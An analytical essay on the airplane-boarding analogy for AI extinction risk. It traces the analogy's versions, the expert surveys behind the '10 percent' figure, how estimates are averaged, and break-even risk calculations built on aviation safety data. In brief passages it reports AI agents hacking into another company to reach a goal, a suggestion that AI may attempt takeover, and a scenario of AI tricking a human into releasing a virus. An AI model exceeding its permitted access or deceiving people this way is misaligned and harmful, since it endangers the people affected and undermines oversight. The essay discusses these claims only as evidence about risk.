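# The airplane-boarding analogy for AI catastrophe risk and where it breaks down

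## The thought experiment and the argument it makes

The airplane-boarding analogy is a thought experiment that compares building very powerful AI to boarding a plane with about a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Almost everyone would refuse to board, and people who use the analogy conclude that humanity should not build such AI either.

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), a guest essay in the New York Times, brought the comparison to a wide public. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for its criticism of social media. The essay opens with a question: would you board a plane if half the engineers who built it told you there was a 10 percent chance that it would crash and kill everyone on it?

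The authors turn to AI in the next paragraph. They write that half the researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, and that AI companies are now "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane." The passenger, who was "you" before, is now everybody, and the companies make the decision to board instead of the passenger. The authors then point to drug makers, who must test a medicine before selling it, and ask that AI development go no faster than safety allows.

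The essay does not return to the plane after that. Most of it concerns a different danger, that AI will master language and use it to manipulate culture and politics until democracy fails, possibly without any physical violence. The plane shows how high the stakes are at the start, but it has little to do with the failure the essay warns about. The essay grants that AI could help to defeat cancer and discover drugs, but argues that the height of the skyscraper is irrelevant if its foundation collapses.

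### Earlier and later versions

Harris and Raskin had used the plane analogy before the essay, with the same engineers and the same odds, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk to a private gathering in San Francisco on March 9, 2023. They added that "we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane." Raskin later used the analogy with the television anchor Lester Holt. According to the transcript in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Holt asked where Raskin personally stood on the 10 percent, and Raskin said "I don't know!" He then described the plane to Holt, who answered "Leave me at the gate!" WilliamKiely (2023), in *Transcript*, posted the exchange on March 23, a day before the essay appeared.

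Somebody may well have applied the plane analogy to AI before that month, and the analogy itself is certainly older. In September 2017, Monroe reported in *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats* that the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan compared a 5 percent chance of catastrophic warming to a one-in-20 chance that the plane you are about to board will crash. Ramanathan said nobody would get on that plane, yet we are willing to send our children and grandchildren. In Scientific American's *The Window Is Closing to Avoid Dangerous Global Warming*, Ramanathan said that we have already put the grandchildren on board. That version is harsher than one in which passengers decide whether to board, because the people on the plane did not choose the risk.

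In an earlier version of the analogy, Stuart Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, imagined a bus driver with all of humanity aboard who speeds toward a cliff and promises that the fuel will run out first. He was answering sceptics who think that superintelligent machines will never arrive, so the analogy involves no odds. By late 2025 he had replaced the bus with a plane. In an interview by Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he described the whole world boarding a plane that takes off, never lands, and has to work perfectly for ever without a prior test.

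The analogy was in wide use again by September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, with no known way to make it safe. In this version, the plane on the runway may be fine, and the warning is about aircraft Boeing has yet to build. This is closer to what AI researchers say about their own products.

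Other versions are looser. Kim Johnston's letter to The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), offers the reader a ticket with a "10%-plus" chance of a fatal crash and doesn't mention engineers in the question. In *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) has a flight attendant give the odds. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* raises the odds to 14 percent and makes the trip a test flight. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) misdescribes the survey's respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin had spoken to.

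These changes of wording matter. An engineer who built the plane has evidence about it, while a flight attendant can only pass on what somebody else said. "Half the engineers" also implies that the other half are less worried, and versions in which one person announces the figure leave out that disagreement. Some versions are set after boarding. *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), an essay drafted on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, compares the public to the passengers of the hijacked plane who voted to fight back. Those passengers could no longer decline to board and had to decide whether to take the controls from the hijackers.

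### From a judgement to an argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for a thought experiment built to draw out a confident judgement, which the audience then carries over to a harder case. He was replying to John Searle's Chinese room, a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Dennett meant the term as a criticism at first, but later came to treat intuition pumps as respectable tools, so long as one checks how they work. He adopted Douglas Hofstadter's advice to "turn the knobs", which means changing one detail of the story at a time to see whether the judgement changes.

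The refusal to board depends on more than the 10 percent figure. It depends on what is at stake. Mekelberg's *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* gives the example of a 10 percent chance of rain, which is a reason to leave the umbrella at home. The refusal also depends on the reason for taking the risk, since a patient with a fatal illness may accept an operation that carries a 10 percent chance of death. Finally, it depends on the source of the estimate. Many people would board anyway if the odds came from a nervous stranger in the departure lounge.

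An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case in which certain features lead to a judgement, observes that a disputed case shares those features, and transfers the judgement. It therefore depends on identifying which features matter. Many differences, such as AI's lack of wings, are irrelevant. Here, a disanalogy means a difference that may change the conclusion. Such a difference can weaken or strengthen the case for refusing. For example, a plane crash leaves the rest of humanity alive to mourn and investigate, but extinction does not, so the plane analogy understates the case for refusing on that point.

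*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again control what happens to them. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, as opposed to a frequency counted from past cases. AI researchers' "p(doom)" estimates are credences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom) as a subjective probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes and notes that no standard method exists for calculating it. People boarding a plane agree on what a crash is, but people differ on whether "doom" covers only extinction or also includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization.

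With those terms the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building superintelligence carries about a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe.
2. You would refuse to board a plane with a 10 percent risk of crashing, and you would be right to.
3. Building superintelligence is like boarding that plane in every respect that makes the refusal right.
4. Therefore humanity should refuse to build superintelligence.

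The argument is persuasive because of premise 2, which hardly anyone disputes. Premise 1 is a claim about the world on which informed people disagree widely. The argument depends most on premise 3, which people who use the analogy almost never state. BrooklynDad_Defiant!, for instance, goes directly from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction to getting off the plane, and then adds a second example, a bottle of water with a 10 percent chance of containing poison. Someone who refuses the bottle loses nothing, because there is other water, and someone who refuses the flight loses little, because there are other flights. If both refusals are so easy partly because the alternatives require little sacrifice, then premise 3 requires that humanity has such an alternative too.

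Instead of using the plane analogy, one could argue from a general rule that nobody may ever risk human extinction for a benefit. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* divides its readers by whether they accept this rule. Those who do can stop reading, since the heads of the leading AI companies have said that AI could cause extinction. Those who think it was acceptable to test the first atomic bomb, when igniting the atmosphere still seemed possible, are open to weighing risks against benefits. The rule is much stricter than the analogy because it forbids a one-in-a-billion risk as firmly as a one-in-ten risk, and few people live by it. Even the physicist Arthur Compton, as *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* recounts, would have halted the bomb test only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded three in a million. Anyone who accepts some risk has to say how much, and the plane analogy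 is meant to show that 10 percent is far too high.

### What corresponds to what

Premise 3 is easier to examine piece by piece. The plane story leaves out some background, including how rarely passengers die on real flights. On US commercial airlines between 2016 and 2024, about one passenger died per 97.7 million boardings, according to the research in GOOD's *Compared to driving, flying is extraordinarily safe*. The imaginary flight is therefore nearly ten million times as deadly as an ordinary one.

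| Element | The plane | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The people who built this aircraft | AI researchers, some of them at the companies building it |
| Odds | A 10 percent chance of a crash on this flight | Credences, often 10 to 20 percent and sometimes far higher |
| Passengers | Ticket holders, who can walk away | Everyone alive, and perhaps everyone who would have lived later |
| Crash | The death of all aboard | Existential catastrophe |
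| Destination | Unstated | Cures, scientific discovery, wealth, if things go well |
| Other flights | Many, with about one death per 97.7 million boardings (GOOD) | Slower or safer ways of building AI, if they exist |
| Staying on the ground | Going home, or travelling by road | A world without superintelligence, with the dangers it already has |

The story doesn't say why the passenger is traveling or what happens to those who stay behind. Most people will unconsciously assume a holiday or a business meeting, a later departure and a safe drive home. But GOOD puts the risk of death in a car or truck at about 626 times that of a commercial flight over the same distance, so on an ordinary day flying is the cautious choice. A 10 percent crash risk would make flying far more dangerous than driving, but the passenger would still be choosing between two risks.

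Such comparisons usually rely on *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and a 10 percent chance of losing $100 has an expected value of $9 minus $10, a loss of $1, so the likely win does not make it a good bet. With a $20 prize, the expected value would be a gain of $8. The plane question includes a probability and a loss but no prize, so readers cannot calculate the expected value of boarding from it.

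A further difficulty with AI is that people disagree about whose losses to count. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is good or bad according to how it affects particular people, here those alive now, so the loss from extinction is about eight billion deaths. On an *impersonal view*, the lives of possible future people also count, whoever they turn out to be, so the loss includes every generation that would have followed. The same 10 percent chance of extinction can therefore mean a much larger expected loss on the impersonal view.

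### Attention, delay or a ban

A passenger can refuse only by staying off the plane, which looks the same whether they are waiting for a repair or have given up flying. Humanity can refuse in more than one way, and people draw at least three conclusions from the analogy.

The mildest conclusion from the analogy is that the risk deserves serious attention. In May 2023 the leaders of three top AI labs and hundreds of scientists signed a statement, which PauseAI reproduces, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The labs kept building AI, which was consistent with the statement, just as a passenger can demand a better inspection and still intend to fly. This mild conclusion survives most objections to the analogy, because it would hold even if the true risk were 1 percent and doesn't depend on any view about AI's benefits.

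Others, including Harari and colleagues and Russell, conclude that development should slow down until it is safer. Harari and colleagues call on world leaders to "buy time" and say that humanity can realize AI's benefits once control has caught up with power. Russell told Whitworth that safe superintelligence is possible, though by a long and difficult path that the industry is not following. He would accept a chance of extinction of at most one in 100 million. A standard that strict could keep the plane on the ground for so long that slowing down would differ little from stopping. Russell also signed an October 2025 letter that called for a ban on superintelligence until its developers can build it safely, which amounts to a conditional delay. Anyone who argues for delay has to show that the extra time would lower the risk.

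The third conclusion is that development should stop. Russell told Whitworth that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, see no way to make an AI that is both superintelligent and safe. On their view, there is no repair to wait for. In politics, calls for a pause and a ban often come together. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who in November 2026 urged Congress both to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence. A pause can end when the engineers change their minds, but supporters of a permanent ban have to defend giving up the destination for good, which is more than anyone asks of the passenger at the gate.

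## What ten percent means for a plane and for AI

The 10 percent in the essay by Harari and colleagues comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group wrote that summer to about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17 percent.

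### The question and the answers

In its main question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It then asked them how good or bad the long-term consequences for humanity would be. Respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, a rapid rise in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In the survey's introduction, AI Impacts asked for "current best guesses".

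*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 559 people answered this question in 2022. The median probability they gave for the worst outcome was 5 percent. The mean was 14 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave zero.

"Extremely bad" is vague, so AI Impacts also asked small random groups more specific questions. It asked 149 people how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked another 162 how likely humans were to fail to control AI and to suffer that outcome as a result, and the median answer was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second scenario can't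 be more likely than the first. AI Impacts suggests that the mismatch is either noise, since different people answered the two questions, or a known bias that makes a more detailed story seem more probable.

Harari and colleagues treated these questions as one. They wrote that half of "over 700" people saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, but the 700 includes everyone who replied to any part of the survey. The claim fits the 162 people who answered the question about control. It nearly fits the 559 as well, but they were asked about "extremely bad" outcomes. The 149 people who answered the most direct question about extinction gave a lower median. The essay also called the respondents "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but all they had in common was a recent paper at one of two conferences, so a student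 with one accepted paper could have been invited.

A more faithful version of the thought experiment would have 100 aircraft engineers, most of whom never worked on this plane. 48 of them put the chance of a crash at 10 percent or more, 25 say there is no chance, and the other 27 are in between. This version is less frightening than the original, but few people would board this plane either.

The "extremely bad" question has one advantage over the extinction questions, because people answering it are told to assume that the machines exist. A passenger likewise wants to know the chance of a crash if the plane takes off. The probability that AI ever causes extinction also includes futures in which nobody builds such AI, so it can be lower than the risk if someone builds it.

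### Later surveys and panels

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. The share who gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the median stayed at 5 percent. But on three versions of the extinction question, with between 655 and 1,321 answers each, Grace and colleagues found that 41 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. The essay's "half" was loosely sourced but close to the extinction answers from a much larger sample later that year.

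Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a researcher, van Erven, who objects that the survey's scenarios leave unclear what the AI can do and when. The article also notes that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, which raises the suspicion that people worried about AI both designed and answered the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. That is a good answer to the charge that worried people skewed the sample, but it doesn't address the vagueness of the scenarios.

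Extinction isn't prominent when researchers name their own concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an open-question survey whose answers were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. This is compatible with the other results, because somebody can worry mostly about misinformation and still say 5 percent when asked about extinction, just as most passengers think more about delays than about crashes.

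In May and June 2026, three years after the 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests. Its paper, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. That probability is 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

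These forecasts fit the plane analogy better than a single p(doom) does, because they compare two courses, slow and rapid progress. The 8-percentage-point difference is only a rough measure of the risk that rapid progress adds, because AI that develops slowly until 2030 could still become superintelligent by 2060, and the experts may also think that a world with rapid progress is different in other ways.

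In a smaller and newer survey, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 9.7 percent of them expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This figure is a share of respondents, whereas the famous 10 percent is an estimated probability of catastrophe. The 9.7 percent therefore leaves out everyone who expects a good outcome but still sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

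### What individual researchers mean by their figures

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is unusually specific because it names both the event (human extinction) and the period (the next decade). The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens the period to "this decade", which would leave little more than four years. The same total risk over that shorter period would mean more than double the annual risk.

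Hinton told the BBC that same month that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* recounts. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two far higher estimates in a note. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

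Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of AI from human feedback, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026. In his Hinton Lecture in Toronto that November, he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and suggested that AI may try to take over within three years (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He gave no percentage for the claim about death, which implies a high probability but not necessarily one above 50 percent. A cause can rank first with much less than half of all deaths if heart disease, cancers and everything else divide the remainder. The claim about death also covers the listeners' whole lives, and an accident that killed them might leave other people alive.

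These statements can't all go on one scale because they describe different events. A crash is a single outcome, whereas AI Impacts asked about extinction together with lasting disempowerment. Suppose somebody's 10 percent consists of 4 percent for extinction and 6 percent for disempowerment. The matching flight has a 4 percent chance of crashing and a 6 percent chance of landing safely in a country the passengers can never leave or help govern. Some people would dread that landing almost as much as a crash, while others would much prefer it.

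Mixing the two outcomes can make AI look deadlier than the respondents think it is. A figure for extinction alone can make it look less deadly, because it leaves out a disaster that kills a billion people and spares the rest. In the analogy, such a disaster is a plane crash for the people it kills. Someone asking whether AI will kill them therefore needs a different probability from someone asking whether humanity will survive.

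### Counted crashes and degrees of belief

Airline safety figures come from counting real flights. The figures for extinction caused by AI are all credences, or degrees of belief, because no such extinction has happened and nobody would survive to record one.

The engineers' 10 percent is a credence too, because the thought experiment is about one particular faulty aircraft, and they can't have counted its crashes. We trust their estimate because we imagine that it rests on tests and studies of past failures. Engineers bend wings until they break, run engines for thousands of hours and study how similar designs failed. They can also combine what they learn. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails on one flight in 1,000, both will fail on about one flight in a million, and engineers can check the first of those numbers on a test bench.

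AI researchers also have evidence, but no agreed way to turn it into odds. The L.A. Times describes how 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. This is evidence that AI systems will do harmful things to reach a goal. How much it should raise anyone's estimate of extinction risk is a matter of judgement, because many uncertain steps lie between a hack and the death of everyone.

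Experts disagree about those steps too. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports a dispute over whether AI could wipe out humanity with a virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a smarter system tricking a human into building and releasing one. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that one misstep in the laboratory ruins the whole thing. Disputes like this can be at least partly tested, and progress on them would give the overall figure more support than another survey would.

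A forecaster can also earn trust through a track record. About ten of every 100 unrelated events they call 10 percent likely should happen. But AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and small changes in wording change their answers a lot. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents one of two nearly identical questions: when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, or when they could do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Given that 69-year gap, it's hard to put much weight on the difference between 5 and 10 percent for extinction.

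Agreement on a number is also weak evidence if everybody has heard the same number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered one of the AI Impacts questions. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine out of ten estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. Language models learn from what people write, so the most likely explanation is that they repeat a figure people often quote. It would therefore be a mistake to count them as 241 more engineers in the airplane analogy.

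### Whether such numbers can guide anyone

The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts rely on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rely on a century of flights, but Hubinger's 10 percent has no such basis. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of AI extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk thinks pooling the estimates doesn't help, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one. This objection has some merit, since averaging removes errors that point in different directions but not errors the experts share.

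Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. Hubinger's estimate is hard to falsify. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't show he was wrong, because an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts says that the forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. But a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about its dangers, and the stated guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The surveys also refuted the once reassuring claim that nobody who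 works in AI is worried about extinction.

Ignorance doesn't make a risk small. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent, nobody can justify one in a million either. Passengers would not be reassured if engineers said they had no idea whether the plane would fly. Shendruk wants people to pay more attention to the harms AI is doing now, such as scams that use faked video. That may be wise, but anyone who sets extinction aside because it is too unlikely is also estimating its probability.

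But the reply "you can't prove the risk is small" could be made about any disaster somebody dreams up, and nobody could take precautions against all of them. We need a positive reason to single out AI, such as the admission by people who build it that they don't know how to control a superintelligence. Even a good reason for concern doesn't show that the risk is 10 percent. I would not trust these credences to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 5 percent one, but they are a reasonable basis for treating the danger as real and paying for research into it.

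### From ten percent down to a tenth of one percent

Suppose half the engineers say 10 percent and the other half say 0.1 percent. The average is 5.05 percent, which is the right figure for a passenger who thinks each group is equally likely to be correct. Nearly all of that comes from the higher estimate, since the average would still be 5 percent if the second group lowered its estimate to zero.

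Another method is the geometric mean, which multiplies the two estimates and takes the square root. It treats a tenfold disagreement the same way in either direction, and here it gives 1 percent. So the same engineers' estimates can yield 5 percent or 1 percent, depending on which method is used to combine them.

Real disagreements are at least this wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The simple average is about 10 percent, and the geometric mean is about 1.5 percent.

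The choice of average matters within a single survey too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered the plainest extinction question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. People can make the same answers sound more or less alarming by choosing which average to quote.

The exact risk hardly matters for the plane. At an airport with 1,000 departures a day, a 5 percent risk would mean 50 crashes a day, a 1 percent risk would mean ten, and a 0.1 percent risk would mean one. Nobody would fly from that airport for a holiday, even at the lowest of these risks, so people would still refuse to board if the engineers' figure were 100 times too high. This is a strength of the analogy, because critics who cut the estimate for AI from 10 percent to 1 percent still leave a risk that nobody would accept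 on a flight.

But people refuse this firmly because an ordinary trip is worth so little compared with a life. The exact figure matters a great deal to a passenger who has to reach a hospital abroad for a life-saving operation, and who might well board at 0.1 percent, hesitate at 5 and stay at home at 10. It also matters to people who think AI's benefits could justify some danger, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has named a level of risk he would accept. If they are right about the benefits, the decision to go ahead could depend on whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent, and the surveys are too imprecise to show which is closer to the truth.

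## Why people refuse a one-in-ten flight

A patient might accept odds that a holidaymaker would turn down, so the refusal must depend on more than the odds. People also refuse because an ordinary trip is worth little compared with a life, they can take a safer flight or another route, and staying at home is safe.

### The break-even risk

A short calculation shows how much danger a trip can justify. Let V0 be the value of the traveller's life if they stay at home, V1 its value if they arrive safely, and p the probability of a crash. Death has a value of zero.

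Staying gives V0 for certain. Boarding gives V1 with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p) × V1. Boarding is therefore better when

(1 − p) × V1 > V0

Dividing both sides by V1 and rearranging gives

p < 1 − V0/V1

The right-hand side is the *break-even risk*, the probability of disaster at which going ahead and refusing have equal expected value.

Suppose a traveller expects to live another 40 years, or 2,080 weeks, and values the trip as much as one extra week of life. Staying home is then worth 2,080 weeks (V0) and a safe trip is worth 2,081 (V1), so the break-even risk is 1 in 2,081, or about 0.05 percent. On a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, this traveller would lose an average of 208 weeks, or four years of life, for the chance to gain one week.

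The extra week represents how much the traveller values the trip, however long it lasts. Someone flying to see a dying parent might value the visit as much as a year of life, which raises the break-even risk to 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent. To justify a 10 percent risk, the trip would have to be worth almost four and a half years of life. Few trips are worth that much, which is most of the reason people refuse so confidently.

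The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of V0 to V1. A traveller with ten years left who also values the trip at one week of life has a break-even risk of about 0.2 percent, four times the younger traveller's, because they have less to lose. The calculation also works when the benefit is extra years of life, which some people hope to get from AI.

### The safer flight at the next gate

Ordinary flying passes this test easily. GOOD published a rate of one death per 97.7 million boardings, taken from Berezovski's *Comparative Risk Metrics for U.S. Commercial Aviation* (2026). That is about 47,000 times lower than the holidaymaker's break-even risk, while the risk on the plane in the story is about 200 times higher than break-even.

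Boeing helps fund the research centre behind the estimate, although the university said the company took no part in the study, according to a Seattle Times article on AviationPros. The estimate also rests on few deaths. US airline accidents killed 73 people in the ten years to 2025, so one large crash would change the estimate noticeably. But MIT researchers found a similarly low risk worldwide, which MIT News' *Study* gives as one death per 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022. Even at that rate, the 10 percent flight is about 1.4 million times as deadly as a normal one.

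Even minor accidents are rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, and only eight of them killed anyone. If one flight in ten had crashed, there would have been almost 3.9 million crashes that year.

Safety rules for new aircraft are similarly strict. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide from the US aviation regulator, explains how a manufacturer can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. The worse the effect of a fault, the rarer it has to be. A fault that could kill or seriously injure a few people should have a probability of no more than about one in ten million per flight hour. A catastrophic fault, which would kill many people and normally destroy the plane, has to be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The design must also ensure that no single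 failure can cause a catastrophe.

The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted the total risk from such faults to stay below one in ten million per hour. They assumed that a plane had at most 100 possible catastrophic faults and gave each an equal share of that risk, which came to one in a billion per hour. If all 100 were exactly at the limit, the risk on a ten-hour flight would be about one in a million, which is 100,000 times lower than the one-in-ten risk in the analogy.

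The FAA warns that these numbers are not targets for the accident rate. They leave out pilots' mistakes, for example, and a low calculated probability doesn't justify ignoring a fault that experience shows can happen. But they explain why a warning of a 10 percent risk is so shocking at an airport. A passenger who hears it learns that something has gone badly wrong with this particular plane, and that the airline should have grounded it.

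The passenger also has somewhere else to go. Suppose another flight to the same destination has a risk of r. Giving up the dangerous plane no longer means giving up the trip, so the value of refusing rises to (1 − r) × V1. Putting this into the formula in place of V0 gives a break-even risk of

1 − (1 − r) × V1/V1 = r

The value of the destination, V1, cancels out because the traveller can get there on either plane, so they should take the safer one. Even a dying patient should refuse a flight with a 10 percent chance of crashing if an ordinary one leaves from the next gate at the same time.

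Driving would be almost as good an alternative. The Seattle Times article gives a rate of 6.9 deaths per billion miles for cars and other light vehicles, which makes a 1,000-mile drive fatal about once in 145,000 trips. The drive is about 14,000 times safer than the flight in the story.

Refusing to fly is wise only if the alternative is safer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. GOOD reports two estimates of the extra road deaths over the next three months, 353 by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and 1,018 by the transport researchers Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan. Many of the deaths in the second estimate were on local roads, so people driving instead of flying can't account for all of them. Even so, some of the people who avoided flying probably chose a more dangerous way to travel.

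Humanity has no ready alternative of this kind for AI. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no tested ones to choose instead. Slower or more cautious ways of building AI might be an alternative, but their risk is also a guess. This weakens the argument, because the easiest reason to refuse the plane is that a safer flight is available. That reason holds however valuable the destination is, but it may not apply to AI.

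Even if the plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing were the only one that would ever fly, a holidaymaker should still stay at home, because a week of pleasure doesn't justify the risk. Boarding would be reasonable only if the destination were worth much more or home were much worse.

### When a reasonable person boards

The table changes those features for a traveller who can't reach the destination any other way. For simplicity, it measures value in years of life and counts the holiday as an extra week.

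| Trip | Expected years if they stay | Expected years if they arrive | Break-even risk | Board at 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holiday | 40 | 40 and one week | 0.05 percent | No |
| Last plane out of a city with a 5 percent chance of destruction | 38 | 40 | 5 percent | No |
| Last plane out of a city with a 50 percent chance of destruction | 20 | 40 | 50 percent | Yes |
| Only hospital that can treat an illness that shortens life by a year | 39 | 40 | 2.5 percent | No |
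| Only hospital that can treat an illness that kills within two years | 2 | 40 | 95 percent | Yes |

The people leaving the city gain only safety from the flight, so they should board whenever the plane is less likely to kill them than staying is. If the flight carries a 10 percent chance of death, they should board once the risk in the city exceeds 10 percent. The decision therefore depends on two estimates, and the one for the city may be as uncertain as the one for the plane.

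The patient has good reason to fly even if the treatment is quite uncertain. Suppose the operation succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the patient with the same two years. A patient who arrives can then expect 21 more years on average instead of 40, and the break-even risk of the flight is still about 90 percent. A patient with the milder illness should stay at home even if the operation always succeeds.

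People also take large risks when they could stay safely at home. Berezovski's study found that climbing Everest is about a million times as dangerous as boarding a US airliner, which works out to a 1 percent chance of death. A climber with 40 years left loses about five months of expected life, so the risk is reasonable if the climb is worth that much to them. These climbers could get a view with less risk, but they want to climb Everest itself.

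Neil Armstrong accepted about the same odds as the passenger in the story. In *Neil Armstrong Looks Back on His Life in the Military and NASA*, Hartman asked him what he had thought his chances were when Apollo 11 lifted off for the first moon landing. Armstrong put the chance of a safe return at 90 percent and the chance of landing on the first attempt at about even. The Taipei Times (2012) reported the same figures from another interview with him.

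These are memories from long afterwards, but NASA's inspector general also puts the risk to an Apollo crew at 1 in 10, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. All 11 crews that flew came home, although a fire on the launch pad had killed three astronauts before the first of those flights. If each flight carried a 10 percent risk, there was about a 31 percent chance that all 11 would return, so the record is consistent with that estimate, but also with a much lower one.

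The same terms apply to Armstrong's choice. Suppose he had 40 years left and valued the flight only for the landing. A 90 percent chance of returning gave him an expected 36 years, four fewer than staying home. Since he had an even chance of landing, a landing had to be worth at least eight years of life to make up for those four. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd for a test pilot who would command the first attempt at a landing and had no safer way to reach the moon. Another pilot with the same facts could reasonably have declined.

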